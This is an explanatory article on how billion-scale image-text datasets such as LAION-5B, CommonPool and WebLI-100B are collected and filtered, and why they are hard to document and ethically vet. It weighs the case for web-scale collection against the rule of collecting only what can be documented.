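# Dataset scale and ethical vetting in multimodal data collection: why large image-text corpora are hard to document and audit

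## How image-text datasets are collected from the web, and what checking one item involves

An image-text dataset is a collection of pictures, each stored with accompanying text. Each item, a picture and its text, is called an image-text pair. Developers use these datasets to train models to connect what pictures show with the words people use for it. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion were trained this way, as was software that finds photographs from typed descriptions. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs and includes an example in which the first result of a search for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset has the caption "sun snow dog".

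Around 2010, the makers of the leading image datasets collected millions of items and paid people to look at them. The largest datasets now hold billions of items, which software gathers from the web, and people look at only samples. These items include photographs of private individuals and works under copyright, and the curators (the people who assemble and release a dataset) mostly do not know which items those are. Vetting an item means checking its provenance (where it came from and what has happened to it since), consent, privacy and potential for harm before anyone uses it. Researchers disagree about what curators should do when they cannot vet every item. Some would collect at scale and use software to filter out the worst items. Others would collect no more than people can document, and still others want documentation methods that can grow with the data.

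### Alt-text, Common Crawl and the CLIP score

Most large open image-text datasets start from alt-text, a written description that a web page's code can include in case an image cannot appear. Visitors rarely see it, but software for blind visitors reads it aloud, and search engines use it to index the page. Dataset curators use it as a caption. Because alt-text is written for other purposes, its quality varies widely, and some of it consists of product names or keywords meant to attract search engines.

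Curators usually get these captions from Common Crawl instead of crawling the web themselves. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. When Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-5B, a recent snapshot held roughly 300 tebibytes of data from about 3 billion pages. Software can find every image tag in the archive's metadata files and copy each image's address and alt-text.

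Much of that text has little to do with its picture, which is why curators commonly sort pairs by CLIP score. CLIP is a model that OpenAI released in 2021, after training it on 400 million pairs that the company did not publish. It has two halves. One turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. For an image vector *u* and a text vector *v*, the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

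score = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the image and text are unrelated by the model's measure. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes a loop in which curators run an existing CLIP model over every raw pair, keep the pairs that score well, and train new models of the same kind on them. For LAION-5B, this filtering removed about 90% of 50 billion raw pairs.

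The score measures how well words fit a picture, so filtering by it keeps a photograph copied from somebody's private account if the caption is accurate and removes a properly licensed photograph if the caption is careless.

### Building CommonPool

CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, shows the whole process at the largest scale any open project has reached. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released it in *DataComp* as the raw material for a contest in dataset design. Contestants all train the same model with the same computing budget and compete by choosing different training data. The curators therefore did no CLIP filtering but supplied the CLIP scores for contestants to use. *DataComp* and a later paper by Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, describe the following steps.

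1. Snapshots. The curators took all of Common Crawl's metadata files from 2014 through November 2022.
2. Extraction. Software copied out each image address with its alt-text, skipped images that had none, dropped exact repeats of the same address and text, and shuffled the rest. About 88 billion candidates remained.
3. Download. Between December 2022 and March 2023 the curators tried to fetch about 40 billion of these images and got about 16.8 billion. Dead links accounted for part of the loss, as did servers that limit rapid requests.
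4. Filtering. One classifier scored the captions for toxic, threatening or sexual language, and another scored the images for sexually explicit content. Discarding what they flagged, around 19%, left 13.6 billion pairs. A face detector also marked the faces it found, so that the download tool could blur them.
5. Removal of duplicates. The curators took out near-copies of the test images on which contestants' models would later compete. That left 13.1 billion.
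6. Release. They drew 12.8 billion pairs at random and published them as a table of links.

Software accepted or rejected each image-text pair. People chose the settings, for example by spot-checking captions from a random subset of a million. The removal of duplicates protected only the contest's tests. If the same photograph appeared at two web addresses, both copies could stay, and the curators warn of duplicate data in the pool. Someone who gets one copy of a picture removed may therefore leave others in.

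### A dataset made of links

The curators publish a link index, a table with one row per image-text pair. A row in CommonPool holds an identifier, the image address, the alt-text, the picture's original width and height, its CLIP scores, the positions of detected faces, and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the image file. The pictures stay on the servers where the software found them. Gadre and colleagues say they don't distribute the images for safety reasons, and add that the dataset is too big to archive. Their licence permits commercial use, but it covers only the table, not the photographs. Anyone who wants the images has to run a script that downloads them again from the listed addresses, so, as Hong and colleagues point out, every user of CommonPool must scrape the web.

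Links to web images stop working over time. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, could retrieve 98.3 million images from the 128 million links in one of CommonPool's smaller releases, or 77%. Older collections have lost more. For the experiments in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026), researchers obtained 1,666,040 of the 3.3 million pairs in CC3M and 7,277,079 of the 12.4 million in CC12M, two early sets of captioned web images. They attribute the shortfall to dead links and call their copies "slightly" smaller than the originals, although about half of CC3M and two-fifths of CC12M were missing.

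The image behind a working link can also change, since whoever controls the address can replace it. A user can detect the change by checking the hash but cannot recover the original image from it. Two people who download the same index a year apart will hold different datasets. An outsider who examines CommonPool today cannot recover everything a developer trained on in 2023.

### The people connected with one photograph

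Hong and colleagues list the parties that handle a picture before it is used to train a model. A wedding photograph can serve as an example.

A guest who appears in the photograph is the data subject. The photographer, who most likely holds the copyright, is the data owner. The photographer's firm, the uploader, puts the photograph on the web to advertise its services. Another company, the site host, runs the website and sets the terms on which people and programs may visit. Common Crawl archives the page, and a curator extracts the image address and the alt-text. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes CommonPool, offers the table for download. A dataset user then runs the script to fetch the photograph and trains a model on it.

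The guest agreed at most to be photographed. Hong and colleagues note that a data subject may not know about an upload or have consented to it. After the wedding, nobody in the example has any reason to contact the guest, and most of them would not know how. One person can also be subject, owner and uploader, as when a woman posts a picture of herself, and she has at least chosen to publish it. But someone who put a holiday picture on a blog in 2014 was not agreeing to its use in training an image generator, a kind of product the public had hardly heard of then.

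With so many parties involved, a complaint can easily reach a point where none of them takes responsibility. Hong and colleagues describe a person who discovered their medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's creators answered that the website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". This is true of an index of links, but the index contained the address of the records, and the script would have fetched them automatically for anyone who used it to download the images.

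### Four questions about one photograph

To vet the wedding photograph properly, someone would have to answer four questions that require very different kinds of work.

To find out where an image came from, the checker starts with its web address. The address may belong to a content delivery network, a company that stores and serves pictures for thousands of unrelated websites, in which case it reveals little about the owner. CommonPool's table does not include the address of the page where the picture appeared, so the checker must search for that page and then work out whether its author made the picture or copied it. Lee and colleagues found ownership so hard to trace that, for their study, they treated whoever placed an image on a web page as its owner.

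Checking an item includes finding out who agreed to what. The photographer may have granted a licence, the firm accepted the website's terms when it opened an account, and the guest may or may not have signed a release form. The table records none of this. Agreements also differ in scope, and permission to display a picture on a firm's website does not cover every later use. In most cases, the only way to find out what the people concerned agreed to is to ask them.

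The picture exposes the guest and anybody in the background. Blurring faces only partly protects them. Gadre and colleagues expect that some people in CommonPool remain identifiable, because the detector misses some faces and captions probably contain names. A checker would therefore have to read the caption along with the picture and look for details such as a house number or a car's registration plate.

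The harm an item could do depends partly on facts that the image doesn't show. A photo of a wedding guest is usually harmless, but it is dangerous if the guest is hiding from a violent former partner. The harm also depends on how the item is used. CommonPool's creators advise against using the dataset for surveillance, military applications, or software that makes decisions about people, but a checker who approves an item cannot know who will download it.

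A checker can partly assess exposure and harm by looking at the photograph, but can learn almost nothing about origin and consent that way. Checking those takes research and correspondence.

### The datasheet

Curators have a standard form for recording what they know about a dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet has seven groups of questions: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The collection questions include whether anyone notified the individuals concerned and in what words, whether they consented, whether they could withdraw later, and whether anyone analysed the likely effects on them.

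Gebru and colleagues want curators to read all the questions before collecting anything, and then to answer them by hand rather than automatically. Much of the purpose is to give curators a chance to change course, since one who has to write "we did not ask" may still decide to ask.

A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole. For a few thousand photographs from one archive, a single answer about consent may be true of every picture. Gadre and colleagues completed a 59-question datasheet for CommonPool, where each answer has to cover 12.8 billion items from all over the web. They state that they did not notify the individuals and that no formal ethics review took place. On the lack of review, they cite LAION-5B's creators, who considered one unnecessary because the data was public and they did not intervene with the people shown. On consent, they reply that they respect robots.txt, a file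 in which a website's operators set out what automated visitors may fetch, and concede that people's images may have gone online without their agreement. Respecting robots.txt therefore doesn't establish that the people in the data consented, since the file is written by the site's operators.

These answers are frank, and a reader learns from them what kind of dataset CommonPool is, but they cannot settle any of the four questions for the wedding photograph. Gebru and colleagues write that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

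### What ten seconds an item would cost

The usual example of a dataset checked by hand is ImageNet, which has just over 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Much of the computer vision of the 2010s relied on it. Its makers collected candidate images from search engines and hired workers to check them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the procedure. Workers saw a category's definition with a set of candidates and marked the images that contained the object. For each category, at least ten people voted on every image in an initial sample, and the makers then collected as many votes on each remaining image as they needed to be confident. Confirming that an image showed a Burmese cat might take five votes, while confirming that it showed a cat of any kind would take fewer. *Patterns,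 predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part over several years.

All that labour went only into checking whether the label was right. The procedure had no step for finding out who took a picture or whether the people in it had consented. A worker might have noticed something alarming in passing, which is an advantage over a pipeline in which nobody looks at the images, but it falls far short of vetting.

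For a sense of how long a look takes, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports a similar task, in which workers chose between two possible labels for a picture. The researchers paid $7.20 an hour and allowed an estimated five seconds per image. Doubling that to ten seconds leaves time for a glance at the picture and another at the caption. With 3,600 seconds in an hour and 2,000 hours in a working year, the labour for *N* items is

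working years = 10*N* / (3,600 × 2,000) = *N* / 720,000

Checking ImageNet's 14 million images would then take about 19 working years, which a team of twenty could complete in one year, and checking CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs would take about 17,800 working years.

The table applies the formula to datasets of increasing size, from LAION-400M to WebLI-100B. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe a community project to let outsiders train models like CLIP without OpenAI's private data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) describe WebLI-100B in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They assembled it at Google DeepMind when the largest reported datasets had around 10 billion pairs.

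| Dataset | Year | Items | Working years at ten seconds an item | Source for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | 14 million labelled images | 19 | ImageNet |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 400 million pairs | 560 | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion pairs | 8,100 | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion pairs | 17,800 | Gadre and colleagues |
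| WebLI-100B | 2025 | 100 billion pairs | 139,000 | Wang and colleagues |

WebLI-100B is the largest disclosed image-text dataset. Companies often keep their training data private, so larger ones may exist. Counting items is also getting harder. In *DataComp-VLM*, Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) pooled 160 existing datasets for a successor to the DataComp contest. They give the pool's size as 6 trillion tokens, the small units into which a model divides text and images. The pool mixes captioned pictures with whole documents and written instructions, so the ten-second calculation can't be applied to it directly.

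Some recent collections are smaller and more selective, but they are often built from older ones. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) cut 2.9 billion raw pairs down to 103.8 million. Nearly all the raw pairs came from LAION and COYO-700M, and COYO-700M itself started as about 10 billion pairs from Common Crawl, according to *DanQing* (2026). Checking each of MONET's items for ten seconds would take one person 144 working years. The manual part of its safety audit covered the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of explicit images. The curators also removed pictures from known stock-photo sites, but state that such exclusions "are not a representation of legal clearance". They would have to research any details of a picture's origin that were not recorded in LAION or COYO-700M.

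A ten-second look at every pair in CommonPool would take one full-time worker 17,800 years, but ImageNet's 49,000 workers could finish in under five months if they all worked full time. At $7.20 an hour, this would cost about $256 million, or two cents a pair. No academic group has that much money, though a few companies do. Each pair would still get only a single glance from one poorly paid person, which is less attention than many ImageNet pictures received.

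Seeking consent for every image in CommonPool would take more than a million working years and cost about $15 billion in wages. This estimate generously assumes that ten minutes is enough to find the page behind an image address, identify the owner and send one message. It excludes any further work when people never reply or the owner cannot name the data subjects. At the same rate, ImageNet's 14 million images would have taken nearly 1,200 working years, so asking permission for each image was already impractical at that size. A curator who wants consent on that scale has to get it in bulk, for instance from an archive that holds the rights to a million photographs and knows whom they show.

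## The case for collecting at web scale and filtering by machine

The curators of the largest datasets accept that nobody can vet every item, but they collect at this scale because models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of loosely captioned pictures have outperformed models trained on what people could label by hand. They make most of their case in four papers, published from 2021 to 2023, on OpenAI's CLIP, Google's ALIGN, LAION-5B and DataComp. They argue that hand-made datasets miss most of the world's variety, that a large volume of data makes up for careless captions, and that models improve predictably as data grows. LAION, the nonprofit behind LAION-5B, adds that an open dataset is safer than a secret one because outsiders can inspect and correct it.

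### The variety that hand-labelled datasets miss

OpenAI's researchers collected their own data for CLIP because they found existing datasets too small. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) count about 100,000 training photographs in each of MS-COCO and Visual Genome, both labelled by paid workers. YFCC100M offered 100 million photographs from Flickr, but many of their titles were file names such as "20160716_113957.JPG", and only 15 million had an English title or description in ordinary language.

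Hand labelling also fixes in advance what a model can learn to tell apart. The version of ImageNet that most researchers train on has 1,000 categories, with a single label for all street and traffic signs, so a model trained on it gains nothing by distinguishing a stop sign from a speed limit sign. Captions have no fixed list of categories. To cover as many subjects as possible, Radford and colleagues compiled 500,000 search terms, about 23 times the number of categories in the full ImageNet. They started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and gathered up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each term.

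CLIP can classify a test's pictures "zero-shot", meaning without training on that test's labelled examples. It compares each picture with a phrase for every category, such as "a photo of a crane", and picks the closest match. CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly this way, compared with 11.5% for an earlier zero-shot attempt. Its score equalled that of ResNet-50, a standard model trained on 1.28 million of ImageNet's labelled pictures.

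CLIP also coped better with unfamiliar kinds of picture. On test sets that show ImageNet's categories in other forms, such as sketches, one typical ImageNet model makes five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. CLIP reduced the gap between the two kinds of test by up to 75%. When the researchers fitted a classifier to CLIP using ImageNet's training pictures, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on the other sets fell slightly. Part of what a model gains from a hand-labelled dataset therefore seems to apply only to that dataset. Radford and colleagues do not commit to a cause for CLIP's robustness, since either the breadth of the data or the use of captions could explain it.

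### How many careless captions replace a clean one

In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested how far volume can substitute for quality in the training data for Google's ALIGN model. They started from the recipe for CC3M, an early set of 3.3 million captioned web images, but dropped most of its cleaning steps to "trade quality for scale". The remaining rules removed pornography, very small pictures, captions shared by more than ten images, and captions shorter than three words or longer than twenty. This left 1.8 billion pairs, with captions such as "file london barge race 2 jpg".

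To measure the trade-off, they trained the same model on CC3M and on random samples of their own data. They then tested how often the model ranked a correct caption first for a picture, and how often the most similar ImageNet training picture belonged to the right category.

| Training data | Correct caption first | Right ImageNet category |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9% | 48.7% |
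| 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1% | 41.3% |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 15.8% | 47.9% |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 23.8% | 51.4% |

At equal size, the cleaned data gave much better results. On both tests, though, matching it took only between two and four times as many noisy pairs, and the web can supply far more than that. Trained on all 1.8 billion noisy pairs, the same model ranked a correct caption first 55.4% of the time.

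This is good evidence about captions but not about vetting, since "clean" here means only that the words fit the picture. The curators of CC3M achieved that with software rules. They also replaced specific terms in captions with more general ones to remove personal information, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models. Jia and colleagues dropped that protection along with most of the other cleaning.

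A larger dataset makes bad captions matter less because their errors partly cancel out. If one picture of a barge has a useless caption, the model still learns what a barge looks like from thousands of others with better captions. Harms don't cancel out this way, since a private medical photograph is just as exposed when the dataset also contains a billion harmless pictures.

### What a larger dataset adds to accuracy

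The claim that models improve predictably rests on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Wang and colleagues give the usual form:

error = α*x*^(−*c*) + ε

Here *x* is the number of training examples, ε is the error that remains however much data the developer adds, and α and *c* are constants estimated from the runs. If *c* is 0.3, each tenfold increase in data halves the part of the error above ε. Under such a law, more data always reduces the error, but each added example helps less than the one before.

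Schuhmann and colleagues compared training on 400 million image-text pairs with training on LAION-5B's 2.3 billion English pairs. They used ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP design that OpenAI had released, and trained each model on 34 billion images, counting repeats. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 73.9% with the smaller set and 75.4% with the larger, a gain of 1.5 percentage points from nearly six times as much data.

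The gain is smaller with less training. Gadre and colleagues report that the two datasets gave 72.8% and 73.1% with the same design and 13 billion images seen. Repetition probably explains much of why the gain is larger in the longer run, where the model saw each of the 400 million pairs about 85 times and each of the 2.3 billion about 15 times. New pairs help most when a developer trains long enough to repeat the smaller dataset many times.

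ALIGN's results show a similar dependence on model size. Training on all the data instead of a random tenth raised the share of correct first captions from 52.0% to 55.4% in a larger model, but only from 36.7% to 37.4% in a small one. The often-cited smooth trend that Radford and colleagues found for CLIP relates performance to computing power. They compared five models across a 44-fold range of computation, all trained on the same 400 million pairs. The evidence for predictable improvement is therefore strongest when data, model and computing budget grow together. Adding data alone brought modest gains on these tests.

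### A pool of 12.8 billion for a training set of 1.4 billion

DataComp complicated the argument by showing that a smaller dataset could produce a better model. Gadre and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 on all 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool and on several filtered subsets, using the same computing budget each time. The best filter kept only pairs that passed two tests. For the first, they sorted the images into 100,000 groups by appearance and kept those in the groups nearest to ImageNet's training images, if they had English captions of reasonable length. For the second, they kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. About 1.4 billion pairs passed both tests, and they released these as DataComp-1B.

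| Training data | Pairs | Approximate times each pair was seen | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private CLIP data | 0.4 billion | 32 | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 32 | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B (English part of LAION-5B) | 2.3 billion | 6 | 73.1% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 12.8 billion | 1 | 72.3% |
| CommonPool, top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 3 | 76.4% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 9 | 79.2% |

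The unfiltered pool did worst, although it was 32 times the size of OpenAI's dataset. DataComp-1B improved on the pool because its curators chose which pairs to keep. Shrinking the pool did not help by itself, since smaller subsets never beat larger ones when the curators cut it at random.

Gadre and colleagues argue that a curator can choose the size of the training set only within the limits of the pool, so the pool is the true constraint. On this reasoning, a strict filter makes a large pool more necessary. The best filter kept about 11% of pairs, which reduced a pool of 12.8 billion to 1.4 billion. A developer with the largest budget would repeat each of those pairs about nine times in training. Applied to a pool of 1.28 billion, the filter left 140 million pairs, and the same developer would have to repeat each one about 90 times.

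LAION's curators write that their dataset is big enough to yield useful collections even after strict filtering. They had already drawn from it 170 million high-resolution images and 120 million that software rated as attractive.

The contest does not establish how large the pool must be. Its smaller pools came with smaller computing budgets, and mostly with smaller models, so no experiment varied pool size alone. Training on only 400 million pairs from DataComp-1B was also enough to beat OpenAI's model. Other sources could partly replace a bigger crawl. Adding 109 million pairs from existing datasets, less than 1% of the pool's size, to subsets chosen by CLIP score raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 1.2 points.

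The headline ImageNet result overstates how well the best filter works in general, because the filter selected pictures resembling those in that test. Filtering raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points over the unfiltered pool, but it raised the average score across 38 tests by only 4.2 points. On tests of matching images with captions, a copy of LAION's simpler filter scored slightly higher than the best filter.

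The pool matters as much as the training set for vetting, because the published index still lists more than 11 billion pairs that the best recipe discards, and anyone can download them. Checking even the 1.4 billion pairs it keeps would take one person about 1,900 working years at ten seconds each.

### From ten billion pairs to a hundred billion

Wang and colleagues built WebLI-100B to test whether the returns continue at a much larger size. They drew random samples of one billion and ten billion pairs from the full hundred billion, then trained models on both samples and the full set. They trained every model on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, so a model trained on the ten-billion-pair sample went through it ten times, and one trained on the full set went through it once. They used software to remove harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language.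 The table gives error rates for their largest model.

| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming the object | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| COCO, finding the picture for a caption | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| Dollar Street, guessing where a picture was taken | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 50.2% | 47.6% |
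| Google Landmarks, naming the landmark | 40.1% | 38.8% |

The differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.9) on the established tests, which mostly reflect Western pictures and captions. The improvement was significant (*p* = 0.002) on the tests of cultural diversity, which use household objects and landmarks from many countries. A smaller model's accuracy at locating Dollar Street pictures rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

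Languages with little material on the web gained more than widely used ones when the dataset grew from ten billion pairs to a hundred billion, and the difference increased with the size of the model. The extra data helped because it included more examples of rare material. Telugu, a language of southern India, accounts for 0.036% of the dataset, which is about 3.6 million pairs in ten billion and 36 million in a hundred billion. For Maori, at 0.001%, the numbers are 100,000 and one million. A model already trained on many varied pictures of dogs gains little from more of them, but it may have had very few Maori captions to learn from.

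This is the best evidence for the variety argument at very large scale, but it covers less than the phrase "cultural diversity" suggests. The largest gains were in guessing where a picture was taken, while recognising objects and landmarks from around the world improved by at most 1.3 points. Better guesses about where photographs were taken also put the privacy of the people in them at risk.

Social bias hardly changed. The models labelled random pictures "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time at both dataset sizes, and their associations between gender and occupation did not weaken. Differences in accuracy between world regions narrowed in all three model sizes tested, while differences between income levels narrowed in some cases and widened in others.

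The researchers built three English sets of five billion image-text pairs each, with one selected by CLIP score, one by a classifier trained to spot mismatched captions, and one at random. The CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on the Western-centred tests, but both filtered sets did worse than the random one on cultural diversity. This creates a tension in the case for scale and filtering, because the usual filter discards some of the rare material that justifies the larger collection.

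Besides enlarging the dataset, rebalancing its languages helped. Wang and colleagues sampled seven under-represented languages more often, raising each to 1% of the training data, and performance in those languages improved markedly with little loss in the others. A larger English-centred crawl also does not serve everyone. *DanQing* (2026) describes large Chinese image-text datasets as scarce and introduces one for that reason, even though earlier Chinese collections contained 100 million and 250 million images.

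### Results from 2026

Meta has come closest to the scale of Google's study, using pictures from its own platforms. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Xray-Visual Models*, started from more than 100 billion images and videos on Facebook and Instagram. They report the resulting image-text dataset as over 15 billion pairs in one place and about 10 billion in another, and they add billions of videos with hashtags. When they kept the number of training steps fixed and increased the number of distinct examples from one billion to five billion, ImageNet accuracy rose steadily. That supports the claim that fresh data beats repeated data, but they tested only sizes below the point where Google's results flattened.

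Meta's team also improved accuracy through selection. Reducing the share of common subjects and repeating rare ones raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.4% to 72.7% in a test with a smaller model. In a separate test, discarding badly matched pairs by CLIP score, together with a small change to the training method, added about another point. Mishra and colleagues describe the posts as public, but that does not establish that the people shown had agreed to this use.

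Longer training on a fixed dataset also brings diminishing returns. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) trained a model on a version of DataComp-1B with rewritten captions and varied the number of samples seen from one to eight billion. Scores rose steeply up to four billion and then more slowly, with little further gain in describing pictures or answering questions about them.

A broader comparison, using a different measure, gives the scale argument some support. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models for reliance on misleading clues. One of their tests, UrbanCars, pastes cars onto city or country backgrounds and adds objects such as a traffic light or a cow. A model that relies on the surroundings will misclassify a pickup truck in a city street. The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on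 the combination of car, background and object it handled worst.

Larger models did no better on this test (rank correlation 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match), but models trained on larger datasets tended to do better (0.41). Filtering also seemed to help. Models trained on a machine-filtered set of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered crawl of 2.5 billion. These models also differ in design, so the averages don't justify attributing the whole difference to curation, as Sarridis and colleagues do. Their comparisons of matched designs do, however, also suggest that curation helps.

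### Open data that outsiders can correct

LAION's curators argued that a public dataset would let anyone repeat an experiment, trace a model's faults to its data and propose corrections. This argument does not depend on accuracy scores. When Schuhmann and colleagues released LAION-5B in 2022, the datasets behind the leading image-text models were private, including OpenAI's and a Google collection of 6.6 billion pairs. Outsiders could test such a model's answers but could not search its training data for the cause of a bad one. Research was therefore concentrated in a few company laboratories.

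The curators released a web page for searching the images by text or by example, and gave each image-text pair software-generated scores for sexual content and watermarks. They labeled offensive material instead of removing it, partly to encourage research on how to filter it, and left each user to decide what to exclude. They warned that their classifiers would miss some harmful images and flag some harmless ones.

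The process has worked at least in part. Outside researchers used similar tools to find problems in LAION-400M, and the curators responded with better labelling in LAION-5B. After an outside investigator reported links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a revised version in August 2024. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) argued that openness is the safest approach because it lets a broad community continually check the data.

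LAION concedes in the same announcement that, as a nonprofit with limited resources, it "cannot single-handedly rectify all publicly available online information" and needs partners with expertise it lacks. It also leaves open how curators can reliably keep clearly illegal material out of a dataset gathered from the web.

The argument from openness is strongest against secret datasets, where nobody outside the company can find such material. It is a weaker reason to release a dataset before checking it, because outsiders can correct only what they find, and they find it after others have downloaded the index. LAION could publish a revised version and urge people to delete the old one, but could not make them.

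### Warnings that did not keep the data in the laboratory

Schuhmann and colleagues call their dataset, LAION-5B, "*not* a finished data product". They recommend it for academic research only and advise against using it in deployed systems without carefully studying the resulting models' behaviour and biases. Jia and colleagues also ask for further analysis of their ALIGN data and model before anyone uses the model in practice. They raise concerns about harmful captions, stereotypes and the mislabelling of religious or cultural items, and want surveillance uses prohibited.

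Companies used LAION's data even though the LAION-5B paper recommends academic use only. The same paper presents Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on subsets of LAION-5B, as evidence of the dataset's value. Its acknowledgements name Stability AI, the company that launched Stable Diffusion as a product in 2022, as a continuing financial supporter of LAION. Google researchers had trained Imagen, another image generator, on part of LAION-400M. In 2024 LAION acknowledged that industry often trains models on open datasets of this kind.

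The curators had no practical way to enforce these advisory warnings once the index was public. LAION asks people who want access to the revised dataset to state their affiliation and agree to research use, but it released the dataset under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits commercial use.

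## The case for collecting no more than can be documented

LAION's curators attached their warnings to data that anyone could already download. Other researchers would set limits before collecting anything. Their rule comes from a paper about language models, programs that learn to predict words, which developers were then training on hundreds of gigabytes of web pages. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) recommends that developers budget for documentation when planning a dataset and "only collect as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget". The rule resembles data minimisation in European law, which limits collection to what the curators' purpose requires rather than to what they can document.

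Under this rule, curators work out the size of a dataset from their budget. If a project has a budget *B*, and each item costs *a* to collect and *d* to document, the largest dataset it may collect is

*N* = *B* / (*a* + *d*)

For web data, the cost of collecting each image-text pair is close to zero. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), an audit of LAION-400M, quotes an estimate by LAION's team that every $5,000 in donations would add at least a billion pairs. If a ten-second look at each pair costs two cents, the same $5,000 would pay for looking at about 250,000 pairs.

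The answer therefore depends almost entirely on *d*, and Bender and colleagues do not specify how thorough the documentation must be. If one datasheet for the whole dataset were enough, *d* would be close to zero and the rule would allow CommonPool, which has a datasheet. But they cite archives as an example of the effort the work deserves, which implies a far stricter standard.

### How documentation debt builds up

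Bender and colleagues warn that developers who collect more data than they can document risk "documentation debt", a term they borrow from software engineering. Developers incur this debt when a dataset is both undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

Documentation debt starts with small omissions. When a curator's software extracts a photograph from Common Crawl, it already has the page address and could save it with almost no extra effort. CommonPool's table leaves that address out, and finding the page later takes a person minutes for each picture.

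If documentation is left until later, the source page may disappear or its owner may stop answering messages, and the missing information can't then be recovered. An example from medical imaging is LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest scans on which four radiologists marked possible tumours. Its curators removed the radiologists' identities. When Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, converted 100 of the scans to a format that records who made each annotation, they could enter only "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel" as the annotator. The curators may have had good reasons for anonymity, but a later user can't find out whether one radiologist was less careful than the others.

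Datasets that reuse earlier collections inherit their gaps in documentation and ethical vetting. MONET takes most of its material from LAION and COYO-700M. Aubin and colleagues answer the datasheet's question about consent with "Consent was not collected by us", and write that they held no formal ethics review because the sources were already public. LAION's curators had given much the same reason for having no review. Both groups could point to an earlier source, but software had originally copied the images without anyone being asked for consent.

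A curator can put off describing what a picture shows, since better software may do it with less work in five years. But facts that are not in the file, such as who took the picture and what the people in it agreed to, become harder to document with time.

Bender and colleagues also doubt that testing a finished model can make up for missing documentation. A tester has to decide in advance which groups to check for bias, and most tests start from the categories that American law protects, so they may miss prejudices that matter elsewhere.

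### What archives decide before they collect

Bender and colleagues take their standard of effort from Jo and Gebru's *Lessons from Archives* (2019). Archivists have collected letters, photographs and records about people for far longer than computer scientists have, and have developed procedures for deciding what to take. Jo and Gebru place collecting methods on a scale from "laissez-faire", where a collector takes whatever is available, to "interventionist", where a collector chooses what to take. They put web crawling at the laissez-faire end and curated archives at the interventionist end.

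They illustrate the second with the Hoover archives at Stanford, whose staff they interviewed. A committee first agrees on a mission statement, which names the subjects the archive covers. A detailed collection policy then sets out what to accept, what to refuse and where to look. When somebody offers a set of papers, professional archivists assess whether it fits the mission, how rare it is and whether its provenance is authentic. Staff then go through the accepted material by document or by folder, and may discard items to protect people's privacy. Archivists record these decisions as well as the contents, so later readers can learn why something is missing.

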